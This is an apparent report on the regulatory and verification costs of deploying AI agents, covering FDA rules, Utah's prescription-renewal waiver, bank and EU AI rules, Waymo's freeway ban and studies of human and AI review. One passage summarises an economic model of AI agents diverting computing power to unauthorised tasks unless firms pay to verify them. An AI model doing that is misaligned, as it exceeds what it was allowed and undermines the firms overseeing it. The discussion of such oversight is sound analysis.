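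Some medical software needs no FDA clearance. Under a 2016 law, software that advises a clinician is not a medical device if it meets several conditions, including that it does not analyse medical images and that the clinician can independently review the basis for its advice. The FDA published a new interpretation of the law in January 2026. In *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, Carey quotes Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, who sees two uses in radiology where the agency has reversed its 2022 position. Because the law excludes software that reads images, the change mainly helps models that work from text, such as radiologists' reports.

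This exemption gives vendors a reason to keep a doctor involved even if the agent no longer needs one. A vendor can avoid FDA regulation by selling advice to doctors, but not if its product acts on that advice itself. Keeping the doctor saves the vendor the cost of permission, while the hospital pays for a review of every case. Covington (2026), a law firm, summarises an August 2026 discussion paper in which the FDA applies similar reasoning to generative AI. The agency considers a tool riskier the more strongly it directs a user towards an action, or if it takes that action itself, and the more harm a wrong output could do.

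### Updating a model after clearance

A clearance covers the device that the company tested. If the company later changes the device in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it has to apply again. It can often use a shorter application, the Special 510(k), which the FDA aims to decide in 30 days. Twelve of the 84 clearances that Innolitics counted were Special 510(k)s. Some were for changes to what the software produced, and others were for changes to which patients it was for.

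Since late 2022 a company has also been able to describe its planned changes, and how it will test them, in its original application. If the FDA authorises this "predetermined change control plan", the company can make those changes without asking again. Only 12 of the 86 AI devices in Innolitics' count mentioned such a plan.

Neither arrangement suits a device that runs on another company's language model. The vendor may replace the model every few months and has no duty to consult the device's maker. In its discussion paper, the FDA asks the public how to deal with such updates, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*. It also raises the possibility of requiring less study before sale in exchange for more checking afterwards. A maker could repeat its original tests at intervals, ask independent clinicians to review a sample of real cases, or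 watch for gradual changes in results. The FDA also asks whether other AI agents could do some of this work.

That would move medical devices part of the way from prior approval to supervision. In the deployment condition, a company would have lower one-off costs and a longer period of use, but higher yearly upkeep.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

FDA clearance does not allow a device to prescribe, because state law reserves that act for licensed people. Utah did not repeal its law, but in January 2026 it agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic, a health-technology company, as long as the company keeps to a contract with safety and privacy terms, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an article in JAMA Health Forum.

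Doctronic's agent renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the agent can renew only what a licensed provider has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days. Human physicians review its output for the first 250 patients, and *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* lists automatic escalation as another safeguard.

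The state has published results for the first five months. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. So in about 6.5% of all cases, the agent recommended renewal and a physician disagreed.

The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has started an independent review. In a sample of 250 cases, for example, the agent would recommend 180 renewals and doctors would reject about 16 of them. With sampling error alone, the true rate of agreement could then be anywhere between about 87% and 95%. Agreement is also hard to interpret without knowing how often two doctors would agree, and it doesn't measure whether patients did better or worse. A wrong renewal can harm a patient,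 but so can a lapse in treatment when a prescription isn't renewed in time.

Doctors were still reviewing the agent's work when Fierce Healthcare spoke to Doctronic, so the trial had not yet tested renewal without a doctor, which the waiver allows. Utah had stopped enforcing a law, but Doctronic was still paying for most of the human labour that the law would have required.

*Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (Medical Economics, 2026) reports that Utah's medical licensing clinicians said the trial had blindsided them. They have a professional interest, but they also have the expertise that a waiver bypasses.

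The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) later examined whether the trial should require access to each patient's health record. It sets out the advantages of access, then compares them with the information that clinicians across the United States usually have when they renew a prescription. This seems the right comparison. If doctors' offices often renew with incomplete records, a stricter rule for the agent would make Doctronic pay to connect to many record systems, and could keep patients in a slower process that is no safer.

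### Banks in the United States and Britain

US bank supervisors don't approve individual agents. Under 2011 guidance on model risk, banks were to list their models, have each one tested by people who had not built it, and monitor its results. On 17 April 2026 the three federal bank regulators replaced that guidance with a more risk-based version (OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026)). The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is aimed mostly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

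The OCC, which supervises national banks, calls generative and agentic AI "novel and rapidly evolving" and excludes both from the new model-risk guidance. A bank that runs several third-party language models therefore has no model-risk guidance that applies to them, although it may keep testing each one under its own policies.

Although the guidance leaves out agents, its general expectations on risk management and governance still apply to banks that use them, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. The new text is softer about enforcement. KPMG (2026) explains that supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, only when poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or breaks the law. Other laws apply whatever the technology. For instance, a lender that refuses someone credit must give specific reasons, even if an agent made the recommendation.

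It isn't clear whether this lowers the cost of getting permission. A bank can start sooner, because no official guidance requires it to validate an agent first. But it also has no list of steps that would satisfy an examiner, so a cautious bank may spend as much as before on tests that regulators don't require. The regulators plan to request information on banks' use of AI, including agents, so the guidance may change again. If the 2011 guidance was holding agents back, large banks should have begun deploying them faster after April 2026.

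British regulators have also chosen supervision. The Financial Conduct Authority, which oversees how firms treat customers, has declined to write AI-specific rules and relies instead on a general duty to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and a regime that makes named senior managers answerable for their areas. Since May 2024, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which oversees banks' financial soundness, has applied its own model-risk principles to banks that use internal models to calculate their capital. Its definition of a model includes qualitative output, so it can cover a language model where the new American guidance would not. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the regulators for a wait-and-see approach that could expose consumers to serious harm.

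A British bank can therefore deploy an agent without asking permission, but a named executive may have to defend the decision later. That gives the executive a personal reason to demand more evidence than the rules require.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include software that assesses creditworthiness, screens job applicants, or sets prices for life and health insurance, as well as AI in many medical devices. Handling household insurance claims is not on the list. A system that only prepares material for a human assessment can also fall outside the category, unless it profiles people. Vendors therefore have much the same incentive under European law as under FDA rules to leave the last step to a person.

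Providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, must manage risks, control the quality of training data, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and show that the system meets the legal requirements before they sell it. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep its logs. Banks that score borrowers must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights.

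None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most of the listed uses, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It was published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The new start date is 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices (Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*).

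Danish Standards says the duties were postponed partly so that technical standards would be ready before they begin. Without those standards, a hospital software company would know that its system must be accurate and robust, but not which test would prove it. The same amending law adds new prohibited practices and expands the enforcement role of the EU's AI Office (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026)). Companies that had prepared for August 2026 paid for compliance early, while competitors that had waited got sixteen more months to comply.

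When the European Commission proposed the act in 2021, it estimated that the provider of an average high-risk system costing €170,000 would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements and €3,000 to €7,500 on verification, or 5 to 9% of the system's cost in total. It estimated that human oversight would cost the deployer €5,000 to €8,000 a year.

These estimates depend heavily on what a company already has. The Commission's supporting study put the cost of a new quality management system at €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it. A maker of medical devices already has one, but a small software company that sells a single product would pay more for the quality management system than for building the product.

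The Commission's €8,000 oversight estimate is too low for an agent whose every decision needs a check, though it suits a system that is checked only occasionally. At the illustrative $6 a review, and ignoring the exchange rate, €8,000 covers about 1,300 claims, whereas the insurer with 100,000 claims pays $600,000.

### Waymo on the freeway

Driverless cars show how permission relates to performance more clearly than any software in a bank or hospital. In California, Waymo needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to drive and approval from the Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. In November 2025 the DMV expanded the area where Waymo's cars could operate, but the company still had to wait for the commission before it could open in San Diego, CBS News reported.

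Waymo has published crash data for 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver, up to June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in comparable places. They had 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death.

An independent study reached a similar conclusion. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a research institute that car insurers fund, counted only crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. Their crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS also warned that the federal reporting system is too poor to monitor a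 large expansion, partly because companies don't have to report how many miles they drive.

On 11 November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". On 5 November three cars had driven into an active construction closure on US Route 101, and on 6 November another had tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

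The DMV argued mainly that this had happened before. In the spring, Waymo had stopped freeway driving and recalled about 4,000 cars after 13 incidents involving closed construction zones (Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*). It gradually resumed freeway driving from late July, and its cars then entered another closure. The DMV acted before a car hit someone because people work on foot in these zones.

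Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions and called them "largely isolated" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). But it also paused driverless freeway rides in every other state, where no regulator had ordered it to.

Both sides can be right, because the 82% figure rests on a human comparison that Waymo built from surface streets, excluding freeways. Crash counts also omit near misses and cars that drive through a closed work zone without hitting anyone. Nobody has published how often human drivers enter closures by mistake, so the DMV had no human rate to compare with Waymo's either.

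Past miles may also be weak evidence of how safe the current software is. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, makes this point in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). He also thinks robotaxis must become "magnitudes safer" than people to expand. He is predicting what the public will accept, and that standard is demanding. A rule that kept out cars with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would leave more people hurt.

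The DMV's order avoided most of that harm because it applied only to freeways. Waymo still provides more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets. By its own figures, its cars have about three fewer injury crashes per million miles there than human drivers, so banning Waymo from all roads would have caused roughly three extra injury crashes for each million miles that people drove instead. The true number would be somewhat lower because people driving their own cars don't cover the empty miles between passengers.

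The case partly supports each explanation of slow deployment. The wait in San Diego was only for permission, since the DMV had already accepted the cars. On the freeways, the immediate obstacle is a legal restriction, but the software's shortcomings led to it. The restriction ends when Waymo shows that its cars reliably detect construction zones and emergency vehicles, and legal work cannot replace that. A company also has to keep earning permission for as long as it operates. California's rules now let local emergency officials declare areas that driverless cars must leave or avoid, and companies that violate these orders can lose their permits (Sierra Daily News).

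### What a month of delay costs

Suppose the illustrative insurer has 200,000 claims a year, twice the earlier number. At a margin of $9.50 each, the agent brings in $1.9 million a year before fixed costs, or about $158,000 a month. If a better product will replace the agent on a fixed date, the insurer loses that amount for every month it waits for permission, or about $17,000 less if it does not pay for upkeep while it waits.

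The loss is much smaller if waiting only delays the agent's three years of use, because the insurer then gets the same money later. At 8% interest, each month of delay costs $24,000 to $34,000, depending on whether the insurer has already paid for the set-up. The $158,000 therefore applies to a field whose products go out of date quickly, which fairly describes AI agents at present.

Fees are small compared with these amounts. If an agent with the same earnings needed 510(k) clearance, the fee would equal about five days of lost margin. A three-month review would cost about $475,000 in lost margin, or eighteen times the fee. A regulator would therefore reduce the cost of permission more by shortening reviews than by lowering fees.

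Some firms lose nothing from a delay. The illustrative agent loses money at 50,000 claims, so an insurer of that size is better off while it waits.

### What approval buys

Approval prevents the harm a faulty agent would cause between its launch and the discovery of the fault. Suppose the illustrative agent may have a hidden fault that causes one $2 million error per 100,000 claims. At 200,000 claims a year, the fault would cost $4 million a year, however the insurer and its customers split the loss. A six-month review costs $950,000 in lost margin.

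If the review is certain to find a fault that people would otherwise take a year to notice in use, it pays for itself when the chance of a fault is above 24%. If people would notice within two months, the harm is at most $667,000 and the review never pays for itself. If each error cost $20 million, as it might when patients die, and the fault went unnoticed for a year, a 2.4% chance of a fault would be enough to justify the review.

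This reasoning favours prior approval for agents whose errors are severe and slow to surface, and supervision for agents whose errors are small and visible. A wrong dose of insulin can kill, for example, while an underpaid claim for spoiled food leads to a complaint. The present rules fit this reasoning fairly well.

The weak point is the condition that the review is sure to find the fault. Rare errors are as hard for a reviewer to detect as they are for the insurer, and the reviewer would need about 300,000 test cases without an error to rule this one out. A six-month review of documents and a few thousand test claims would probably miss the fault, and the insurer would have lost the $950,000 for nothing.

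Evidence on cleared AI devices suggests that reviews miss faults. Branden Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 60 of 950 AI devices had a total of 182 recalls, about 43% of them within a year of authorisation. The count leaves out bad devices that companies never submitted because they knew the FDA would examine them, so it understates what the system prevents.

Firms and regulators are also likely to judge this trade-off in their own favour, because delays and mistakes affect them differently. The insurer bears the whole cost of a delay but only part of the harm from a mistake, since some customers never sue. A regulator gets blamed for a visible accident but gets little criticism when benefits arrive late.

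### Sandboxes and waivers

A regulatory sandbox lets a firm test a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, with relaxed or adapted rules. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the best-known one in 2016 and in 2025 added a programme in which firms such as NatWest and Monzo test AI with real customers. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that start-ups in the original sandbox raised about 15% more capital after they entered it. That suggests investors valued the regulator's attention, but it doesn't show that customers got better products.

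Utah's waiver has produced the most informative result so far of any waiver for AI agents, because it shows how often an agent agreed with doctors on real patients, which no laboratory test could have measured.

John Nay and Troy Paredes, in The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI's Frontier*, argue for permanent change instead. They want regulators to hire more engineers, adapt requirements written without agents in mind, and use AI agents to do a preliminary check of permit and licence applications, much as software now does for some rooftop solar systems. Both work for Norm Ai, an AI company that would benefit from these changes. Faster screening would shorten the queue, but applicants would still have to collect the same evidence.

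Utah's waivers last from one to three years. With three years of use, the illustrative agent breaks even at about 73,700 claims a year. With one year, it needs about 179,000, because the insurer has to recover the whole $1.5 million set-up cost before the waiver expires. A single hospital or insurer may therefore be unable to afford to take part under a short waiver unless it expects the waiver to become law, but a short waiver can still attract a vendor that hopes to sell the same agent in other states later.

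## What does it cost to check an agent's work and reorganise around it?

Even if a regulator allows an agent to act, the deployer has to decide how closely people will check its work. Review is the largest item in the illustrative insurer's budget, at $600,000 a year, and its cost rises with the number of claims. The insurer also has to change its adjusters' jobs from handling claims to checking them, which can lower output for a while.

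### Two cost curves

Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu set out an economic model of checking in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. Each task in the model has two costs. The cost to automate is the task's difficulty divided by the computing power and knowledge available to AI, so it falls as companies add computing power. The cost to verify, or to find out whether the result is right, depends on people:

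cost to verify = w × t / S

Here w is an expert's wage, t is the time until the outcome is known, and S is the expert's experience. A programmer learns almost immediately whether code compiles, while an investor may wait years to learn whether a company was worth buying. Experienced people can often judge the outcome early, which lowers the cost, but they also earn more. If an adjuster with twice the experience earns three times the wage, checking costs 1.5 times as much.

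The verification time t includes the whole wait until the true outcome is known, not only the minutes spent checking, because someone is responsible for the outcome until then. In the deployment condition, most of the cost of this wait is part of the expected loss from errors, so adding the two would count it twice.

A firm automates a task when doing so costs less than the wage of the person who does it now. It can afford to check the work when checking costs less than its verification budget, the most it would pay to be sure of the result. These two conditions divide work into four zones. The insurance examples are illustrative.

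| Zone | Cost to automate | Cost to verify | Example at an insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Low | Affordable | Paying for food that spoiled in a power cut |
| Runaway risk | Low | Unaffordable | Estimating what an injury claim will cost over ten years |
| Human artisan | High | Affordable | Inspecting a burnt house |
| Pure tacit | High | Unaffordable | Deciding which new kinds of risk to cover |

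The "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that firms can profitably automate minus the share they can afford to check. More computing power pushes the first share towards 100%. The second share depends on experienced people, and automation can make them scarcer. Juniors learn by doing routine work, so fewer become experts if agents do that work. Experts who correct an agent also produce training data that helps the next agent replace them.

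In the model, firms keep deploying agents even when checking gets too expensive. Tasks in the runaway risk zone are still profitable to automate, so competing firms automate them without checking the results, and other people bear part of the harm. Experts keep checking where errors cost the deployer a lot, as in health care and finance. Review costs should therefore slow agents down mainly where law or liability forces firms to pay for review.

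Catalini, Hui and Wu don't calibrate their model to data or estimate how much work falls into each zone or how fast the gap is growing, so the model explains how unchecked deployment could spread without showing that it has. More checking may not always help, either. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models firms that can pay for verification to discourage their agents from diverting computing power to unauthorised tasks. If all firms verify more but keep the same amount of AI, people aren't necessarily better off, because wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which partly restores the agents' incentive to divert computing power. A coordinated shift of some spending from AI capacity to verification can help.

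### How much checking pays

Suppose the illustrative claims agent makes errors in 3.5% of claims, and an adjuster who checks a claim with an error catches it about 71% of the time. Checking every claim then leaves errors in 1% of claims, and checking a random fifth of them leaves errors in 3%. The table gives the combined cost per claim of review and the remaining errors.

| Claims checked | Review | Errors left | Total if an error costs $400 | Total if an error costs $40 |
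|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | $6.00 | 1% | $10.00 | $6.40 |
| One in five | $1.20 | 3% | $13.20 | $2.40 |
| None | $0 | 3.5% | $14.00 | $1.40 |

On average, 40 checks at $6 each prevent one error, so checking saves money only when an error costs more than $240. Firms therefore stop checking low-stakes work first. An insurer might keep adjusters reviewing water damage claims but let the agent settle spoiled food claims without review.

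Random sampling is never the cheapest option in this example, but it lets the insurer estimate how often the agent is wrong. Checking one claim in five takes 20,000 checks a year and finds about 500 errors, or ten a week. If a model update doubled the error rate, the insurer would probably notice within two or three weeks.

Choosing which claims to check works better than sampling at random. If the insurer could pick out the 20% of claims that contain 80% of the errors, it would spend $1.20 on review and leave errors in 1.5% of claims. The total would be $7.20, less than the cost of checking everything. Pal and Bhattacharya offer some evidence that firms can predict where errors will occur. They simulated an agent that always chose the most common next step in a company's purchasing records. The frequency of that step in past cases predicted the agent's accuracy on new cases to within 3.4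 percentage points on average. A language model would be harder to predict, since it doesn't simply copy the most common past decision.

The insurer's decision also depends on how much of each loss it bears. If a customer receives too little and never complains, the customer bears the loss. If the insurer bears only a quarter of the $400 loss, checking every claim costs it $7 a claim and checking none costs it $3.50. Not checking therefore saves the insurer money, but it raises the total cost, including customers' losses, from $10 to $14 a claim. In this example the insurer stops checking once it bears less than 60% of the cost of its errors.

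### Can AI check AI?

An AI reviewer could cost much less than an adjuster, but *Some Simple Economics of AGI* warns that this saving could be an illusion, because the agent and its reviewer may share the same blind spots. The deployer would see more checked work and fewer reported errors, but the errors that neither system can recognise would remain.

The value of an AI reviewer therefore depends on how many of the agent's errors it shares, and so cannot catch. Suppose it costs $0.50 a claim and catches 70% of the errors it does not share. If it shares none, review and remaining errors together cost $4.70 a claim, less than half the $10 with an adjuster. If it shares 60% of the agent's errors, the total is about $10.60. In this example, the AI reviewer is cheaper than the adjuster as long as it shares fewer than about 54% of the agent's errors.

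Several experiments show gains from AI review, most of them modest. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports that on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, going from one round of AI criticism to four raised accuracy from 62.7% to 66.1% and the cost per attempt from $0.47 to $0.77. A second round improved one model, Qwen3.7-Max, by almost 11 points and made another, Kimi-K2.7-Code, slightly worse.

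Checking long tasks costs more. In *VeriHarness* (2026), using AI to pick the best of several attempts cost $1.44 a task with one model and $3.92 with another, not far below the adjuster's $6. Some errors survived when every attempt contained the same mistake and an AI challenger upheld it, as the blind-spot argument predicts.

Using a different company's model as the reviewer may help. In *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an economist had OpenAI's Codex attack results that Anthropic's Claude had proposed, and Codex caught three false claims that Claude would have presented as theorems. The author cautions that one example can't show how often this works. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) finds that a group of AI verifiers greatly reduces the remaining errors, but at a steep cost because each answer needs several model calls.

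AI can also sort work for human reviewers. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a system that rejects as many wrong answers as possible while limiting how many right ones it discards, and passes the rest to experts. The system helped resolve three open conjectures in the Langlands programme, a branch of mathematics, and experts confirmed the results. An insurer could use the same method to decide which of the agent's proposals adjusters should read.

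*Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) points out that even perfect AI checking would not provide a person who accepts responsibility. Where the law holds whoever signs the work responsible for it, that person has a reason to read it no matter how many models have approved it.

### What doctors save when they check AI notes

The best field evidence on review comes from AI scribes, which record a doctor's conversation with a patient and draft the medical note. Scribes aren't agents, because they don't act on their own. But doctors have to correct and sign every note, so trials of scribes show how much time they save once review is counted.

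In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Paul Lukac and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles randomly assigned 238 doctors to use one of two AI scribes or their usual method for two months. Doctors using Nabla cut the time they spent on notes by 9.5% compared with the control group, while those using Microsoft's DAX Copilot saved no significant time. Nabla users got 41 seconds faster, going from 4 minutes 30 seconds a note to 3 minutes 49 seconds, and the control group got 18 seconds faster, according to 24x7. The average effect is small partly because doctors used the scribes in only about 30% of visits.

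A second randomised trial found a larger saving. In *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, Afshar and Baumann (2026) gave 66 clinicians at the University of Wisconsin an AI scribe at different, randomly chosen times. The scribe saved them about 20 minutes of note-writing a day. Clinicians also seemed to do less work outside working hours, but that result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers excluded extreme values.

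These trials measured time from computer logs, which can include time when a note is simply left open on the screen. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan, Rafi and colleagues, 2026) instead used observers to time nine clinicians in Singapore over 169 consultations. Documentation time, which included reviewing, editing and copying the AI's note into the record, fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per patient. Total time per patient fell from 13.7 to 13.2 minutes, but this difference was not statistically significant. The clinicians were experienced users and chose which sessions to use the scribe in, so the study probably shows the scribe at its best.

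Checking an AI tool's work can take up some of the time the tool saves. In a simulation reported in *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, AI scribes cut the time that primary-care clinicians spent writing notes by 69%, but the clinicians then spent extra time reviewing and editing, and their visits were not significantly shorter.

The errors are frequent enough to need that review. The UCLA doctors reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally". *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care* reports that 6 of 68 AI-drafted orthopaedic notes received a low rating because of critical inaccuracies. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes an error that was easy to spot, in which the stomach drug pantoprazole appeared as *plantenzorg*, Dutch for "plant care". The cardiologists also found a draft note that advised a patient to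 continue chemotherapy, advice that was outside their field and would have been easier to miss.

Clinicians who save time on notes with AI scribes have seen few extra patients. A non-randomised study compared 1,809 clinicians who adopted scribes at five US institutions with 6,770 who didn't. Adopters spent 16 minutes less on documentation per eight scheduled hours but saw only half a patient more each week, worth $167 a month, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*. The time saved adds up to about 80 minutes a week, but clinicians get it a minute or two at a time, and a clinic can't fit another appointment into those minutes without changing its schedule.

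Wisconsin saved money in another way, by cutting its use of remote human scribes. The number of clinicians using them fell from 250 to 35, and the cost fell by $4.4 million. Doctors already had to check the human scribes' notes, so replacing the scribes cut a wage bill without creating a new kind of review. The switch may not save doctors much time, because human scribes were already saving them time. A human scribe programme at two academic emergency departments cut documentation time by 36%, according to *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*.

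### Why hospitals still hire radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2025 US training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology posts. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* (2025) that radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by roughly a third over the same years, so the real increase was much smaller, but demand showed no sign of falling.

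One reason is that reading scans is only part of the job. A 2013 study of radiologists in Vancouver found that they spent about 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest supervising scans, talking to other doctors, teaching and doing similar work. Software that halved their reading time would free only about 18% of the day, and hospitals can use that time for the growing number of scans that doctors order.

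Another reason is that a radiologist usually still reads every scan. AI can save work even under that condition, as a trial in Sweden showed. Two radiologists there normally read each screening mammogram. In the MASAI trial, Veronica Hernström, Kristina Lång and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to that system or to one in which AI scored each scan for risk. In the AI group, two radiologists read the scans with the highest scores and one read the rest. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group and found 338 cancers, compared with 262 in the other group. A 2026 follow-up found no increase in cancers that appeared between screenings.

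The trial is a successful example of choosing which cases get more review. It saved so much because Sweden was already paying for two readings of each mammogram. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each one, so there would be no second reading to drop.

Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023) gave 180 radiologists chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. The predictions didn't improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, because they gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgement, though both came largely from the same image. The researchers concluded that it would usually be better to assign each scan to either the AI or a radiologist than to both.

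### Careless reviewers

Reviewers can also trust AI too much. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified 80% correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified 82% and 46% correctly.

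Better AI can make reviewers less careful. In a field experiment, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua (2022) had 181 recruiters assess 44 job applications each, with AI advice of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and judged the applications less accurately than those with the worse AI.

Errors are also harder to spot when they are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff search luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Adjusters checking an agent that is nearly always right are also looking for something rare.

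Careless review can cost more than it saves. Without checks, the illustrative agent's errors cost $14 a claim, so the $6 check pays for itself only if adjusters catch at least 43% of the errors. If tired adjusters catch 40%, review and the remaining errors cost $14.40 a claim, 40 cents more than having no review.

Some firms have little reason to want careful review. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims flagged by software over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said the process sped up payment and didn't stop anyone from getting care. At $200 an hour, 1.2 seconds of a doctor's time costs about seven cents. A law that requires a person to make the decision therefore adds little cost or protection unless regulators also look at what the person does.

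Reviewers may also lose the skill that makes their checks useful. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to spot growths in the bowel. Before the AI arrived, doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of procedures. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the procedures they did without AI. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics could explain part of the drop, but the result is consistent with Catalini, Hui and Wu's concern about experience.

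*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats careless review as a problem of workflow design, because people check more when checking takes less effort or when they can see the consequences of an error. It argues that telling reviewers to be more careful "treats attention as a personality trait". An insurer could apply this by showing adjusters the policy clause and photograph behind each proposal, so they don't have to search the file. It could also slip in claims with known errors to measure how many adjusters catch.

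### Why output can fall before it rises

Checking an agent's work is a new job that staff have to learn while still doing their old one. Firms that adopt a major technology spend time on training, new procedures and software. Accountants record that time as a cost rather than an investment, so measured productivity falls at first and rises when the investment pays off. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson (2021) call this pattern the productivity J-curve.

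Suppose the illustrative insurer's adjusters spend 30 minutes on each claim and handle 25,000 claims a quarter, which takes 12,500 hours. In the first quarter they spend 2,500 hours on training and tests, so they handle only 20,000 claims and output per hour falls by 20%. An insurer that judged the project at this point would cancel it. In the second quarter half the claims go through the agent, and the adjusters, still slow at reviewing, take 20 minutes on each of these. They average 25 minutes a claim and handle 30,000, which clears the first quarter's backlog. Once every claim goes through the agent and a check takes nine minutes, 25,000 claims a quarter need only 3,750 hours.

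The Wisconsin hospitals had a similar dip when they introduced their scribe. A change to the note template cut the accuracy of diagnosis codes, which hospitals use for billing, from 79% to 35%, according to *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (2025). Accuracy recovered after the team redesigned the template and trained the users. The hospitals found the problem because they were auditing codes during a trial run. Without such audits, a hospital might have noticed only when insurers rejected its bills.

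The best firm-level evidence comes from Kristina McElheran and colleagues (2025), who studied tens of thousands of US manufacturers using Census Bureau data from 2017 and 2021. Adopting AI lowered productivity by 1.33 percentage points on average in the short run. Firms that expect to gain more are more likely to adopt, which hides part of the loss. After correcting for this, the researchers estimated a drop of about 60 points. Among firms that had adopted before 2017, those that survived grew faster later.

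The direction of these results is more credible than their size. The 60-point estimate depends on a statistical method that measures the effect only on certain firms, and few companies could survive such a drop for long. The long-run gain leaves out firms that failed, so it may overstate the average adopter's gain. The data also predate today's agents and cover industrial AI, such as systems that inspect parts or predict breakdowns. A bank that adopts an agent doesn't have to rearrange a factory floor, so its dip could be shallower.

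The study does suggest one cause that could apply to offices. Older factories lost the most, and about a third of their loss came from abandoning structured management practices, such as tracking performance against targets. The insurer could make the same mistake if it stopped measuring its adjusters' decisions because the agent now wrote the first draft.

### Redesigning the work

An insurer that adds an agent to its existing process may save very little. If an adjuster still reads the whole file, forms a view and then compares it with the agent's, the check takes as long as the old job. To redesign the process, the insurer has to decide which claims the agent settles alone, which ones an adjuster checks and which the agent never handles. It also has to change what adjusters see, who may overrule the agent, how corrections reach the vendor, and how managers judge adjusters whose main work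 is now finding mistakes.

Much of Wisconsin's preparation had little to do with the model. Operations staff and researchers formed joint workgroups, connected the scribe to the health record, wrote training guides and patient leaflets, and built a dashboard to track use and accuracy. The vendor could update the scribe without notice, so the team also tested every two weeks for sudden changes in how clinicians used it. This monitoring continues after the redesign, so some of the workflow cost recurs every year.

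The clinicians mostly welcomed the change. Of ten interviewed after the trial, seven called their experience very positive, and nearly all said they would be disappointed or would consider leaving if the hospital removed the AI scribe. It took over typing, which few doctors enjoy, while the doctors still made the decisions and kept their pay. The remote human scribes lost work and had no say in the choice.

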